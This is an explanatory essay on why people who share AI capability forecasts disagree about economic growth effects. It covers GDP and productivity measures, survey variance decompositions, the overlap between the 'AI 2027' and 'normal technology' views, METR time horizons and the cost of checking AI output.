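# Why people who agree on AI capability forecasts disagree about their consequences

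## Capability forecasts, impact forecasts and the terms used to measure them

People who expect the same advances in artificial intelligence often expect very different economic effects. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas argue that an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening and will continue, but they think it extremely unlikely that advanced economies will grow by more than 10 percent a year in the next 10 to 15 years. Some of the people who build AI systems expect far more. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, advised readers on X to include "economic doublings" in their expectations for the 2030s. Moll and Imas take this to mean growth of 100 percent a year, though the phrase doesn't specify how often the economy would double and could also describe a doubling every three or four years. Anthropic's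 chief executive, Dario Amodei, has spoken of growth of 10 to 15 percent a year, and Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote of 30 percent or more in his essay *Situational Awareness*.

A capability forecast predicts what AI systems will be able to do, at a stated cost and reliability, by a date. An impact forecast predicts what happens to output, jobs, safety or power once those capabilities exist. Cost and reliability belong in the definition because a system that drafts a sound contract one time in five, at a thousand dollars a try, can draft contracts but would not replace a lawyer. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, AI company staff and others, and counted a capability only if an AI system could do the work as cheaply and reliably as people do today. They also told respondents that regulation, social norms or difficulty integrating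 a new tool could delay its use. Most published numbers about AI and growth are what Karger and colleagues call joint forecasts, which combine how capable the systems become with how far they spread.

### From a working model to a larger economy

For AI to raise measured output in commercial contract review, a model must first be able to do the task. A company must then build a product around it that opens the client's files, keeps them confidential and flags the clauses where its reading is uncertain. Lawyers must adopt the product and use it on most contracts. The law firm must reorganise its work, deciding who checks the model's work, who is responsible for a missed clause, what junior staff do and how to bill for a job that takes ten minutes. Output then rises only if the firm finds buyers for more reviews or the lawyers use the time saved for other work that people will pay for. Finally,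 statisticians must record the gain.

Losses at each step of this chain multiply. If AI can do half of the tasks in an occupation, and people use it a quarter of the times those tasks come up, it does an eighth of the work, however well the model scores on tests.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic's research institute, turns the chain into a model of the US economy up to 2030. Each scenario specifies the share of tasks that AI affects, how widely people use it on those tasks, the gain per task, the split between automating a worker's task and helping the worker with it, and the number of new tasks that arise for people. It also includes two measures of how hard displaced workers find it to move. The share of tasks is close to a pure capability forecast, and the breadth of use is a forecast of diffusion. The gain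 per task depends on both, since a strong model saves little time in a badly organized office.

In the paper's middle scenario, called "substantial," AI can do much more work than people use it for. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, the plain-language companion to the paper, describes AI that can do half of all knowledge work by 2030, mostly on its own, while people still do most knowledge work without it. Across the whole economy, people use AI for 12 percent of tasks in this scenario, compared with 4 percent in the "modest" scenario and nearly a third in the "extreme" one, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026).

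In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor divide the path from AI research to widespread use into four stages. Invention means new AI methods, innovation means products built on them, adoption means a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion means the wider social process by which use grows. Different factors limit the speed of each stage, and each is measured differently. In World Bank slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan matches benchmarks to models, "uplift" studies (which test how much a tool helps professionals) to products, surveys to early adoption, and economic indicators to diffusion. Someone who cites a benchmark and someone who cites productivity figures are therefore describing different stages, and both can be right at the same time.

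### The measures at the end of the chain

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the sum of the value that every producer in a country adds. A bakery that turns two dollars of flour and power into a five-dollar loaf adds three dollars of value. Real GDP is GDP adjusted for inflation, and real GDP per person divides that by the population. "Growth" in this debate nearly always means the yearly percentage change in real GDP or real GDP per person. Population growth makes little difference when the rival forecasts are 4 percent and 30 percent.

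Labour productivity is output per hour worked. Total factor productivity, or TFP, is the part of output that measured labour and capital do not explain. *What's the difference between Labor Productivity and Total Factor Productivity?*, from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, compares three firms that dig trenches. Alice's ten workers dig a mile a day by hand. Bob's two workers dig a mile a day with an excavator, so his labour productivity is five times hers. But the excavator costs as much as eight workers, so both firms use the same total inputs and have equal TFP. Carlos also has two workers and an excavator but digs a mile and a half a day, so his TFP is 50% higher, perhaps because he schedules better or trains his drivers.

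An approximate equation, which the same agency gives in its handbook chapter *Office of Productivity and Technology*, ties the two measures together:

growth of labour productivity ≈ growth of TFP + (capital's share of income × growth of capital per hour worked) + (labour's share of income × growth in the skill mix of the workforce)

In the United States, about 40 percent of income goes to capital. If firms raise their capital per hour worked by 5 percent, by buying servers for example, labour productivity grows by about 2 percent, even if they find no better ways of working and TFP stays the same. The same beliefs about AI will therefore usually produce a smaller forecast of its effect on TFP than of its effect on labour productivity. GDP growth is roughly the growth in labour productivity plus the growth in hours worked. If AI puts people out of work and they don't find new jobs, output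 per hour could rise quickly while GDP grows slowly.

Economic historians use the term general-purpose technology for one that most sectors use, that keeps improving and that prompts further inventions, such as electricity or the computer. Nearly everyone in the dispute puts AI in this class, but they draw opposite lessons from it. The economist Charles Jones finds the record of such technologies discouraging. Timothy Taylor, who edits the journal that published Jones's argument, summarised it in *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), on his blog Conversable Economist: average US income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1870, through electrification, the combustion engine, antibiotics, the transistor and the internet. None of them visibly changed the long-run rate, though it may have taken all of them to keep it at 2 percent. People who expect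 AI to break this trend answer that those technologies took over only some tasks, and that a system able to do almost any task has no precedent. Both sides use the historical growth rate as their baseline, though the history cannot settle the dispute.

### Levels and growth rates

A level is how large the economy is, and a growth rate is how fast the level changes. Moll and Imas recommend first deciding how much richer people will be in 15 years, then working out the growth rate that this level implies. If the economy becomes *L* times as large over *T* years, the yearly growth rate *g* satisfies (1 + *g*)^*T* = *L*. Becoming twice as rich in 15 years requires growth of 4.7 percent a year, and becoming ten times as rich requires 16.6 percent.

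| Growth per year | Size after 15 years | Size after 30 years | Time to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.35 times | 1.8 times | 35 years |
| 4.7% | 2 times | 4 times | 15 years |
| 10% | 4.2 times | 17 times | 7.3 years |
| 16.6% | 10 times | 100 times | 4.5 years |
| 30% | 51 times | about 2,600 times | 2.6 years |
| 100% | about 33,000 times | about 1 billion times | 1 year |

The bottom row is arithmetic and nobody's forecast. Someone who expects a few yearly doublings in the 2030s presumably expects them to stop.

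Growth will not jump to a new rate overnight, and a slow start means it must be faster later to reach the same level. If the economy is to double in 15 years but grows at the usual 2 percent a year for the first five, it must then grow by 6.1 percent a year for the next ten. To grow tenfold in 15 years after the same start, it must grow by nearly 25 percent a year for the last ten.

Confusing a level with a rate can make two forecasts look closer together or further apart than they are. Karger and colleagues cite a Penn Wharton Budget Model projection of a 1.5 percent gain by 2035, and an OECD projection of 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year over ten years in the countries most exposed to AI. The figures look similar, but the first is a level and the second is an annual rate, which adds up to between 4 and 14 percent over the decade. In the scenarios of Korinek and colleagues, GDP in 2030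 is 1.6, 8.3 or 32 percent higher than it would be without AI. Spread evenly over the four years from 2026, the 32 percent gain would add about 7 percentage points to growth each year, but growth in that scenario reaches 15 percent in 2030 because most of the gain comes at the end.

The parties also disagree about where "explosive" growth begins. Tom Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, sets the threshold at 30 percent a year. An essay in Asterisk, *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026), sets it at ten times today's rate or more. In August 2026 Moll and Andrew Ho had to agree on a number when they bet $240,000 against $60,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen. Under their written terms, *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill's side wins if US real GDP per person in any quarter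 up to the end of 2033 is at least 15 percent above its previous peak, meaning the highest quarter on record up to a year earlier. Comparing with the peak keeps a rebound from a deep recession from counting. If official statistics ever add AI systems to the population, the bet will still count only humans.

At odds of four to one, MacAskill's side breaks even on average if it has a 20 percent chance of being right. The bet is a good example of an impact forecast stated clearly enough to be proved wrong, but its threshold is so high that income per person could grow by 12 percent in each of the seven years to 2033, more than doubling, and Moll would still win.

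### What "modest" can mean

In Anthropic's "modest" scenario, GDP in 2030 is 1.6 percent higher than it would be without AI. That is more than $500 billion a year, but the effect is similar to the internet's and would be hard to see in macroeconomic data. Moll and Imas consider growth of 4 to 5 percent a year a more reasonable baseline than double digits and call it "already massive". Such growth is modest only compared with 30 percent, and is more than twice the American average of the last 150 years, though South Korea and other countries catching up with richer ones have grown faster for decades. "Modest" can therefore describe both a forecast that AI will have a barely noticeable effect on the economy and a forecast that incomes will double by the early 2040s.

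Others mean that the effects will come late. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades. They call it a "normal" technology, a term they also apply to electricity and the internet. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, thinks AI will probably be the most transformative technology of the modern era, but that the large gains must wait until machines can do nearly all of the tasks that other tasks depend on. People with this view can agree with a technologist about AI's effects by 2060 and disagree only about its effects by 2035.

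For now, small effects of AI and late ones look the same. Korinek and colleagues point out that muted labour-market data fit a world in which AI never matters much and the very beginning of their extreme scenario equally well. In their model, the scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027, so a quiet economy in 2026 doesn't prove either view.

Effects can also be modest in the chosen measure and large outside it. Korinek and colleagues leave out what AI does for people at home, which lies mostly beyond GDP. If a tenant has a chatbot explain her lease instead of paying a lawyer, she is better off while GDP is slightly lower. Taylor raises the possibility that longer healthy lives will matter more than any increase in output. GDP also misses some gains in the activities it covers. Statisticians estimate government output mainly from what the government pays its workers, so a state school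 that teaches twice as well on the same payroll shows little or no gain. The Stanford economist Phil Trammell went so far as to say, in an interview with the research organisation Epoch AI, that real GDP "is not a quantity". Its growth is an average that weights each good by its share of spending, so a good that becomes abundant and nearly free soon carries almost no weight.

These are fair complaints about GDP, but they explain little of Moll and Imas's dispute with the AI companies. Amodei and Aschenbrenner stated their forecasts as growth rates, and MacAskill accepted the official series as the test. The measurement problem matters more for claims that AI has changed, or will change, nothing important.

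A forecast that AI will have small effects may rest on low expectations of the technology. Daron Acemoglu's low estimate of AI's contribution to productivity depends on his judgement that AI can reliably and profitably automate few tasks in the near term. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* explains that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel reached a much higher figure from the same formula by using different assumptions. The estimates differ in good part because the economists disagree about what AI can do, so more capable AI could resolve that disagreement.

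In the strict sense, the modest-impact view holds that AI may become highly capable while economic change stays within historical experience for a decade or more. To distinguish this view from one based on low expectations of capability, one can ask forecasters how their impact forecasts would change if AI could do most cognitive work tomorrow, as cheaply and reliably as people. Those who expect little impact because they expect low capability should raise their forecasts a great deal. Moll and Imas would raise theirs far less, since they already assume a capabilities explosion and argue that other conditions must also hold before growth reaches double digits. Narayanan and Kapoor are harder to classify. They say their argument for slow impact applies however fast AI methods improve, but they also consider superintelligence, as people usually conceive it, an incoherent idea. Their expectation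 of slow economic impact may therefore rest partly on a capability forecast.

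## How much of the disagreement is about impact

In *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025), the economist Tom Cunningham gathered fourteen published estimates of how much AI will add to yearly growth. They range from 0.07 percentage points, estimated by Daron Acemoglu, to 30, from a simulation by Epoch AI. Cunningham sorted the forecasters into AI insiders on one side and economists and institutionalists on the other, and concluded that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." In his view, the two sides differ mainly over how fast AI's capabilities will improve, and much less over how quickly firms will adopt it or how readily people will accept services from machines instead of people.

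The assumptions behind the numbers mostly support him. Acemoglu assumed that AI could help with 20 percent of the tasks in the US economy, and that firms would find it profitable to automate 23 percent of those within ten years, or 4.6 percent of all tasks. If firms save 27 percent of labour costs on each, and labour is a little over half of all costs, TFP would be 0.71 percent higher after a decade. The collection includes two estimates by Anton Korinek. In 2023, with Martin Baily and Erik Brynjolfsson, he assumed that AI would make cognitive workers 30 percent more productive, and calculated 2.8 points of extra growth a year. In 2024, with Donghyun Suh, he assumed that machines would be able to do every task within 20 years, and calculated growth of about 18 percent a year. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* lists three questions that separate Acemoglu's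 figure from Korinek's, and the first is again which jobs AI can automate.

Other entries fit the conclusion less well. Economists at Goldman Sachs assumed in 2023 that AI could take over up to a quarter of current work, and put the gain at about 1.5 percentage points a year. In Epoch AI's simulation, growth can pass 20 percent a year when AI does only 30 percent of tasks. Part of this gap still comes from capability, because the simulated economy is on its way to full automation and spends more than a tenth of world output on computing in anticipation. But whether investors would spend that much, and how fast the spending would raise output, are economic questions. The largest number in the collection comes from this simulation, but its lead author, Ege Erdil, said he did not personally expect the US economy to grow by an average of 30 percent a year over the next ten years.

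A more basic problem with comparing published forecasts is that the forecasters did not all consider the same AI. Korinek and Suh reported growth for several speeds of automation, but Acemoglu considered only the automation he thought realistic within ten years. Nobody can tell from these forecasts what Acemoglu would expect if AI could do every task, or what Epoch's modellers would expect if it could do 4.6 percent of them. To separate disagreement about capabilities from disagreement about impact, one has to ask all the forecasters about the same AI.

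### A survey that fixed the capabilities

Karger and colleagues ran their survey between mid-October 2025 and the end of February 2026. They invited 4,866 economists and AI specialists, and about 3 percent finished the survey, which took eight hours on average. The final sample had 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies and 25 AI policy researchers. Karger and colleagues group the last two as "AI experts". They also surveyed 38 superforecasters (people with the best records in forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the public.

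Every respondent read the same three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030. An AI system counted only if it was as reliable as professionals and its computing cost was no higher than the salary of a suitable 2025 professional for the same working time. The descriptions did not cover adoption, so a respondent could believe the most advanced one would come true and still expect firms to be slow to buy such systems.

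| | Slow progress | Moderate progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance software jobs | AI can do about half of those that take a person 8 hours | AI can do almost all that take up to 5 days | No human freelancer outperforms AI |
| Research | Literature reviews as good as a capable PhD student's | Automated labs make fast but incremental advances | Years of research take days, weeks or months |
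| Novels | Need heavy human rewriting | Publishable after normal editing | Good enough for a Pulitzer Prize |
| Household robots | Load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly | Do so in any US home, as fast as most people | Work in any home in the world, faster than most people |
| Economists' average probability | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |

In the rapid scenario, one AI agent can write a prize-worthy novel, turn it into a film and negotiate both contracts, while other agents run the publishing house and the studio with the skill of highly competent chief executives. Respondents estimated how likely it was that a panel of experts, looking back at the end of 2030, would most often choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. They then forecast growth both all things considered and assuming that a given scenario had come true. The figures below are medians. "2030" means average yearly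 growth from 2025 to 2029, and "2050" means the same for 2045 to 2049.

| Group | 2030, overall | 2030, if rapid | 2050, overall | 2050, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Economists gave moderate or rapid AI progress a 61 percent chance, yet their overall forecast for annual economic growth is barely above the 2.4 percent that the US averaged from 2021 to 2025. Even in the rapid scenario, where AI can outwork every freelance programmer and run a film studio, their median forecast is below the 4.1 percent that the US averaged from 1951 to 1973. In that scenario, about 23 percent of economists expected growth of 5 percent or more by 2030, compared with 36 percent of AI experts.

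In their written explanations, economists most often cited slow and uneven diffusion, with electrification, cars and personal computers as examples. Others pointed to an ageing population, falling immigration and trade wars, or to the years it takes to build power plants and data centres. Karger and colleagues found that the fifth of respondents with the highest growth forecasts tended to expect scientific breakthroughs large enough to outweigh all these drags on growth. Some of them doubted that US GDP would still be a useful measure after so much change.

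Two comparisons suggest that economists' beliefs about AI progress had little to do with their growth forecasts. Economists who gave the rapid scenario an above-median probability forecast 2.6 percent growth overall for 2030, and the rest forecast 2.2 percent. When both groups assumed rapid progress, the first forecast 3.3 percent and the second 3.5 percent. The other comparison is with a separate panel of experts, who answered a shorter version of the survey in February 2026. The median economist on that panel gave rapid progress a 20 percent chance, compared with 10 percent for the median economist in the main survey, but both forecast 2.5 percent growth for 2030.

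### Splitting the variance

Karger and colleagues then measured how much each kind of disagreement contributes to the spread of forecasts. Respondents had given three growth figures overall and three for the rapid scenario: a middle forecast, a low figure with a one in ten chance that growth would fall below it, and a high figure with a one in ten chance that growth would exceed it. The researchers fitted a bell curve to each set of three. From the two curves and the person's probability of rapid progress, they calculated what the person must expect if progress is not rapid. Someone who forecasts 2.5 percent growth overall and 3.3 percent with rapid progress, and gives rapid progress a 14 percent chance, must expect (2.5 − 0.14 × 3.3) ÷ 0.86, or about 2.4 percent, if it is not. This step merges the slow and moderate scenarios into one.

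They then combined everyone's curves into a single distribution of possible growth rates and split its variance, a measure of how spread out the rates are, into four parts.

| Source of the spread in growth forecasts | Economists, 2030 | Economists, 2050 | AI experts, 2030 | AI experts, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each forecaster's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% | 79.7% | 65.1% |
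| Disagreement between forecasters about growth within a scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% | 14.3% | 31.1% |
| Each forecaster's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 5.0% | 5.5% | 3.3% |
| Disagreement between forecasters about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

Economists forecasting 2030 disagreed roughly fifty times as much about growth at a given level of AI as about the level of AI itself. The same pattern held for their forecasts of jobs and wealth. Karger and colleagues concluded, contrary to Cunningham, that experts differ mainly over what highly capable AI would do to the economy.

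Most of the variance comes from each economist's own uncertainty about growth, even with the scenario settled, rather than from disagreement between economists. Much of that uncertainty must be about recessions, wars and government policy rather than AI. If rapid progress is ruled out, the standard deviation of the economists' pooled growth forecast for 2030 falls only from 1.49 points to 1.36. If rapid progress is certain, it rises to 1.98, so economists are less certain about growth in the scenario where AI matters most. *We are driving in the fog* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that in July 2026 more than 200 economists and 16 Nobel laureates called for urgent action to understand what AI will do to jobs and productivity.

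### Why the result depends on whom one surveys

The share that comes from disagreement about capability is small for a reason that simple arithmetic can show. Call a forecaster's probability of rapid progress *p*, and call *D* the extra growth that the group as a whole expects if progress is rapid. The two scenario rows of the table then come from these formulas:

disagreement about which scenario will happen = *D*² × (variance of *p* across forecasters)

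uncertainty about which scenario will happen = *D*² × (average of *p* × (1 − *p*))

Both parts shrink towards zero if rapid progress makes little difference to growth, however much people disagree about *p*. For the economists' 2030 forecasts, the two parts together make up about 5 percent of a variance of 2.23, or 0.11. Dividing that by 0.14 × 0.86 and taking the square root gives a *D* of about 1 percentage point.

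A quarter of the economists put the chance of rapid progress at 6.7 percent or less, and another quarter put it at 20 percent or more. If rapid progress adds 1 percentage point to growth, moving from 6.7 to 20 percent raises a growth forecast by 0.13 points. That is much less than the spread in economists' forecasts of growth if progress is rapid, the middle half of which run from 2.9 to 4.5 percent. If rapid progress adds 15 points, the same change raises the forecast by 2 points.

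Because the effect grows with the square of *D*, a large enough *D* would reverse the survey's finding. If nothing else changed, disagreement about scenarios would match disagreement within them if *D* were about seven times larger, or roughly 7 points of growth. At 15 points, it would be about four times as large. The finding is already reversed in Karger and colleagues' worked example. They imagine one forecaster who gives rapid progress a 40 percent chance and expects 8 percent growth from it, and another who gives it a 10 percent chance and expects 6 percent. Both expect growth of 2 to 2.4 percent otherwise. Disagreement about the scenario accounts for 11 percent of the variance in this example and disagreement within scenarios for 3 percent, so Cunningham would be right about these two forecasters.

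The survey therefore mostly covered people who think that even very advanced AI would add a point or two to growth, and it included few of those who expect 15 or 30 percent growth. The separate expert panel of February 2026 included 51 computer scientists. Their median growth forecast for 2030 with rapid progress was 5 percent, against 3 percent for the panel's economists, and a quarter of the computer scientists expected more than 9 percent.

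The two camps disagree about both the probability of advanced AI and its effect. Neither disagreement alone explains the gap between their forecasts, because the probability and the effect multiply. Suppose an economist gives rapid progress a 14 percent chance and expects it to add 1 percentage point to growth if it happens, while an engineer gives it 60 percent and expects it to add 15. AI then adds 0.14 points to the economist's growth forecast and 9 points to the engineer's. The economist's figure would rise to 0.6 if they accepted only the engineer's probability, and to 2.1 if they accepted only the engineer's view of the effect. Most of the gap closes only if the economist changes both beliefs. This is compatible with Cunningham's evidence, since the forecasters in his collection who assume the most capable AI also tend to assume that it will transform the economy, but it does not support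 his claim that the two camps agree on the economics.

The gap between the camps had not narrowed by the autumn of 2026. Pethokoukis (2026), in *Transformative AI Faces an Untransformed Economy*, cites a spring 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, where several of Karger's co-authors work. About 80 percent of the economists, and about the same share of AI experts, superforecasters and the public, thought the world would have changed little by the end of 2030. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has argued that US GDP could reach $44 trillion by 2030 under conditions like a technological singularity, according to EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026). The economists' median forecast in the earlier survey would put US GDP at $43.7 trillion in 2050, in constant dollars. A self-described sceptic writing in Asterisk in August 2026 suspects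 that the two sides differ more in their starting beliefs than in their beliefs about AI. Karger's results are at least consistent with that, since economists wrote more about historical growth rates and past technologies than about the details of the scenarios.

### What could have tilted the survey

Karger and colleagues note that each scenario combines several abilities. Two people who both assume "rapid progress" may therefore picture different AI, one imagining very capable software with much less capable robots and the other imagining both as very capable. One may also picture AI that barely qualifies as rapid progress, while the other pictures AI far beyond that. The method counts the resulting difference in growth forecasts as disagreement about economics, though it is disagreement about AI. They think the effect is small, because respondents who departed from the descriptions mostly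 did so in the same direction, towards faster software and slower robots.

Merging the slow and moderate scenarios has a similar effect. Economists disagreed about how likely slow progress was, with the middle half of their estimates ranging from 17 to 60 percent, and this is then counted as disagreement "within" a scenario. But a rough calculation from the gap between their median forecasts for slow and moderate progress, 2.0 and 2.6 percent, suggests that the merger accounts for only about 1 of the 16.1 percentage points.

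The survey screen also displayed historical data prominently, which Karger and colleagues think may have drawn forecasts towards past growth. If so, respondents actually expect rapid progress to have an effect larger than 1 point, and capability accounts for a larger share of their disagreement. The instructions included the average probabilities that an earlier expert panel gave to the same three scenarios, including 22 percent for rapid progress. Respondents who relied on those numbers would have disagreed less about capability. When the researchers pooled the curves, they cut off the tails at 10 percent growth so that a few extreme answers would not dominate the variance, though some AI experts had forecast growth well above that.

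Some people's answers also contradicted each other. A person might give rapid progress a high probability and a high growth rate, but give an overall range so narrow that no forecast for the other scenarios would be consistent with it. Karger and colleagues dropped these answers from the decomposition. For growth in 2030, they dropped 7 percent of economists and 22 percent of AI experts. A high probability of rapid progress makes such a contradiction more likely, so dropping these answers may have removed some of the people who most expected rapid AI progress.

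Most of these problems would make the survey understate disagreement about capability, but they would have to be very large to overturn a ratio of fifty to one among economists. They matter more when applying the result to people who work on AI, because the survey included few of them.

### What both camps accept about strong AGI

The best evidence for Cunningham comes from people whose views are further apart than those of any two groups in the survey. *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others published in April 2025, is a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon surpasses people at everything. In the same month, Narayanan and Kapoor published their argument that AI is a normal technology. In July, some of these authors spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and found none. In November, they and the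 computer scientist Nicholas Carlini set out their shared views in Asterisk, in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

The essay's argument depends on the concept of "strong AGI", meaning AI that learns, adapts and works autonomously at least as well as top humans at virtually everything, faster and cheaper. Until strong AGI exists, even the *AI 2027* team expects AI to behave broadly like a normal technology. When AI takes over one task, people move to another, and the remaining tasks slow the whole process. Industries hand work over slowly, as they come to trust the systems and rebuild their workflows. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that if strong AGI is developed and deployed within the next decade, their normal-technology view will have failed or stopped being useful. They don't expect that to happen, because their capability forecast is that there will be many jobs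 in which people outperform the best AI for at least the next 50 years.

So on the largest question these two camps appear to agree about the economics and disagree about the AI. Their agreement is narrower than it looks, because Narayanan and Kapoor regard strong AGI as a joint property of a system and its environment, which developers can reach only through a long feedback loop with the real world. By the time a system meets this standard, much of the slow work that their argument about diffusion relies on has already been done. We can therefore infer little from their concession about AI that matches top professionals at the same cost but that few firms have yet put to use. Karger and colleagues asked economists to imagine something close to this, and the economists forecast growth of 3.3 percent.

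The essay said it was possible that by 2027 or 2028 AI would match or beat the best humans on every benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, the leading models of 2025. By December 2026, a year later, AI had largely solved many of the benchmarks that were hard in 2025, so that prediction is on course. Narayanan and Kapoor had warned that high scores would not mean that AI could replace software engineers. The *AI 2027* team agreed that there was a gap but thought it was smaller.

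They also expected that in early 2029 the world would still look basically as it did in 2025, that people would still do most jobs, and that AI would be unable to discover new science independently. People still do most jobs, but the prediction about science has already failed in mathematics. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about distances between points in a plane that Paul Erdős posed in 1946. In November Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs that settled VP versus VNP, a question about the limits of efficient computation that had been open since the late 1970s. A proof needs no laboratory and a computer can check it, so mathematics is the field where Narayanan and Kapoor's feedback loop with the real world should matter least.

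The two sides also no longer clearly agree that strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029. In the essay, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen gave 2030, 2035 and 2033 as the years by which they thought it as likely as not to exist, all later than the dates they had given in April 2025. A year later the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. Both sides wrote in the essay that AI would probably still fail regularly at tasks people find fairly simple, such as shopping online, filing taxes and scheduling meetings. They would not be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI still could not reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website.

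## Why a demonstrated capability may not be usable at work

AI could match the best people on every leading benchmark and still be unable to book a flight reliably, because benchmarks score a fixed set of tasks, while employers want finished work at a known price, with mistakes that are rare or easy to spot. Two people can therefore accept the same benchmark forecast but interpret it differently. One takes "AI will do tasks that take a person a week" to mean that firms can hand over a week's work, while the other takes it to mean that AI will complete half of the week-long tasks in a test marked by a program. They disagree about construct validity, which is how well a test measures what people use it to infer.

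### What a time horizon leaves out

Much of the debate about AI progress uses the time horizon, a measure from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays software engineers and other specialists, with about five years' experience on average, to complete most of its tasks as fast as they can. It then runs each AI agent on every task six times and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time a person needs. The 50 percent time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve predicts a 50 percent chance of success. It measures how hard a task the agent can manage rather than how long the agent takes, which is usually several times less than a person needs.

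In March 2025 the horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

A 27-hour horizon means that the model fails half of the tasks of that length. Anyone who needs better odds must give it shorter ones. METR (2026), in a note on its modelling assumptions, gives the conversion:

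horizon at success rate *p* = 50% horizon × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/*β*)

Here *β* measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, and METR estimates it separately for each model. If *β* is 1, a model with a horizon of 27 hours at 50 percent success has a horizon of 6.75 hours at 80 percent, 3 hours at 90 percent and about 16 minutes at 99 percent. METR doesn't publish a 99 percent horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. The 16-minute figure is therefore an extrapolation, but it is relevant because most employers would want a success rate much nearer to 99 percent than to 50.

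Failures are also unevenly spread across tasks. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A user who knew which tasks were in the first group could rely on the agent completely for those.

METR compares the agent with people who are new to the project, such as freelancers or new hires, so an 8-hour horizon doesn't mean that AI can do what an employee who knows the client and the code does in a day. The tasks also have clear success criteria that a program can check, and METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks and much worse when people judged the whole result. Its November update added tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR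 asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

The growth trend in time horizons is better established than the horizon of any one model. In March 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the test contained few tasks that long. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by ErnestScribbler (2026), allowed for errors in the human completion times. This changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change a horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The true horizon of a model measured at 27 hours might then be as short as 12 hours or as long as 62.

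Extending the trend is also a problem because one tenfold increase in time horizon can be much easier than another. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recomputed the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally hard for AI. Progress from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

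### Two sums an employer has to do

Most jobs have many steps, and small error rates build up over them. If one error spoils the job, an agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time completes a 20-step job correctly about 82 percent of the time (0.99^20). At 95 percent per step, that falls to 36 percent. To get 99 jobs in 100 right, the agent needs 99.95 percent per step. This calculation treats errors as independent and unrepaired, so it underestimates agents that check their own work. If the agent with 99 percent accuracy per step notices and fixes half of its errors, it gets about 90 percent of the jobs right.

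What an 82 percent success rate is worth depends on what happens to the other 18 percent. Using AI pays when:

cost of the AI's attempt + cost of checking + (chance of failure × cost of redoing the work) < cost of a person doing it

Suppose a job takes a person four hours at $50 an hour, or $200. An AI attempt costs $10 and succeeds 80 percent of the time, and a person redoes the failures from scratch, which adds $40 on average. Using AI therefore saves money only if checking the result costs less than $150. If a program can check it for $5, the total is $55 and the firm saves almost three quarters of its cost. If an expert needs three hours to check it at the same hourly rate, the total is $200 and the firm saves nothing.

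Checks also miss some errors, and the cost of a missed error depends on the damage it does. The next table shows the cost of the same hypothetical job in five uses, at success rates of 80 and 95 percent. Paying a person to do the job would cost $200 in every row.

| Use | Checking | Damage from an error that gets through | Total cost at 80% | Total cost at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code with an automatic test | $5, catches every error | none | $55 | $25 |
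| Analysis that an expert must retrace | $150, catches every error | none | $200 | $170 |
| Ideas for an advertisement | none | $100 | $30 | $15 |
| Supplier contract that a manager reads for an hour | $50, catches 9 errors in 10 | $10,000 | $296 | $119 |
| Payments that go out unchecked | none | $10,000 | $2,010 | $510 |

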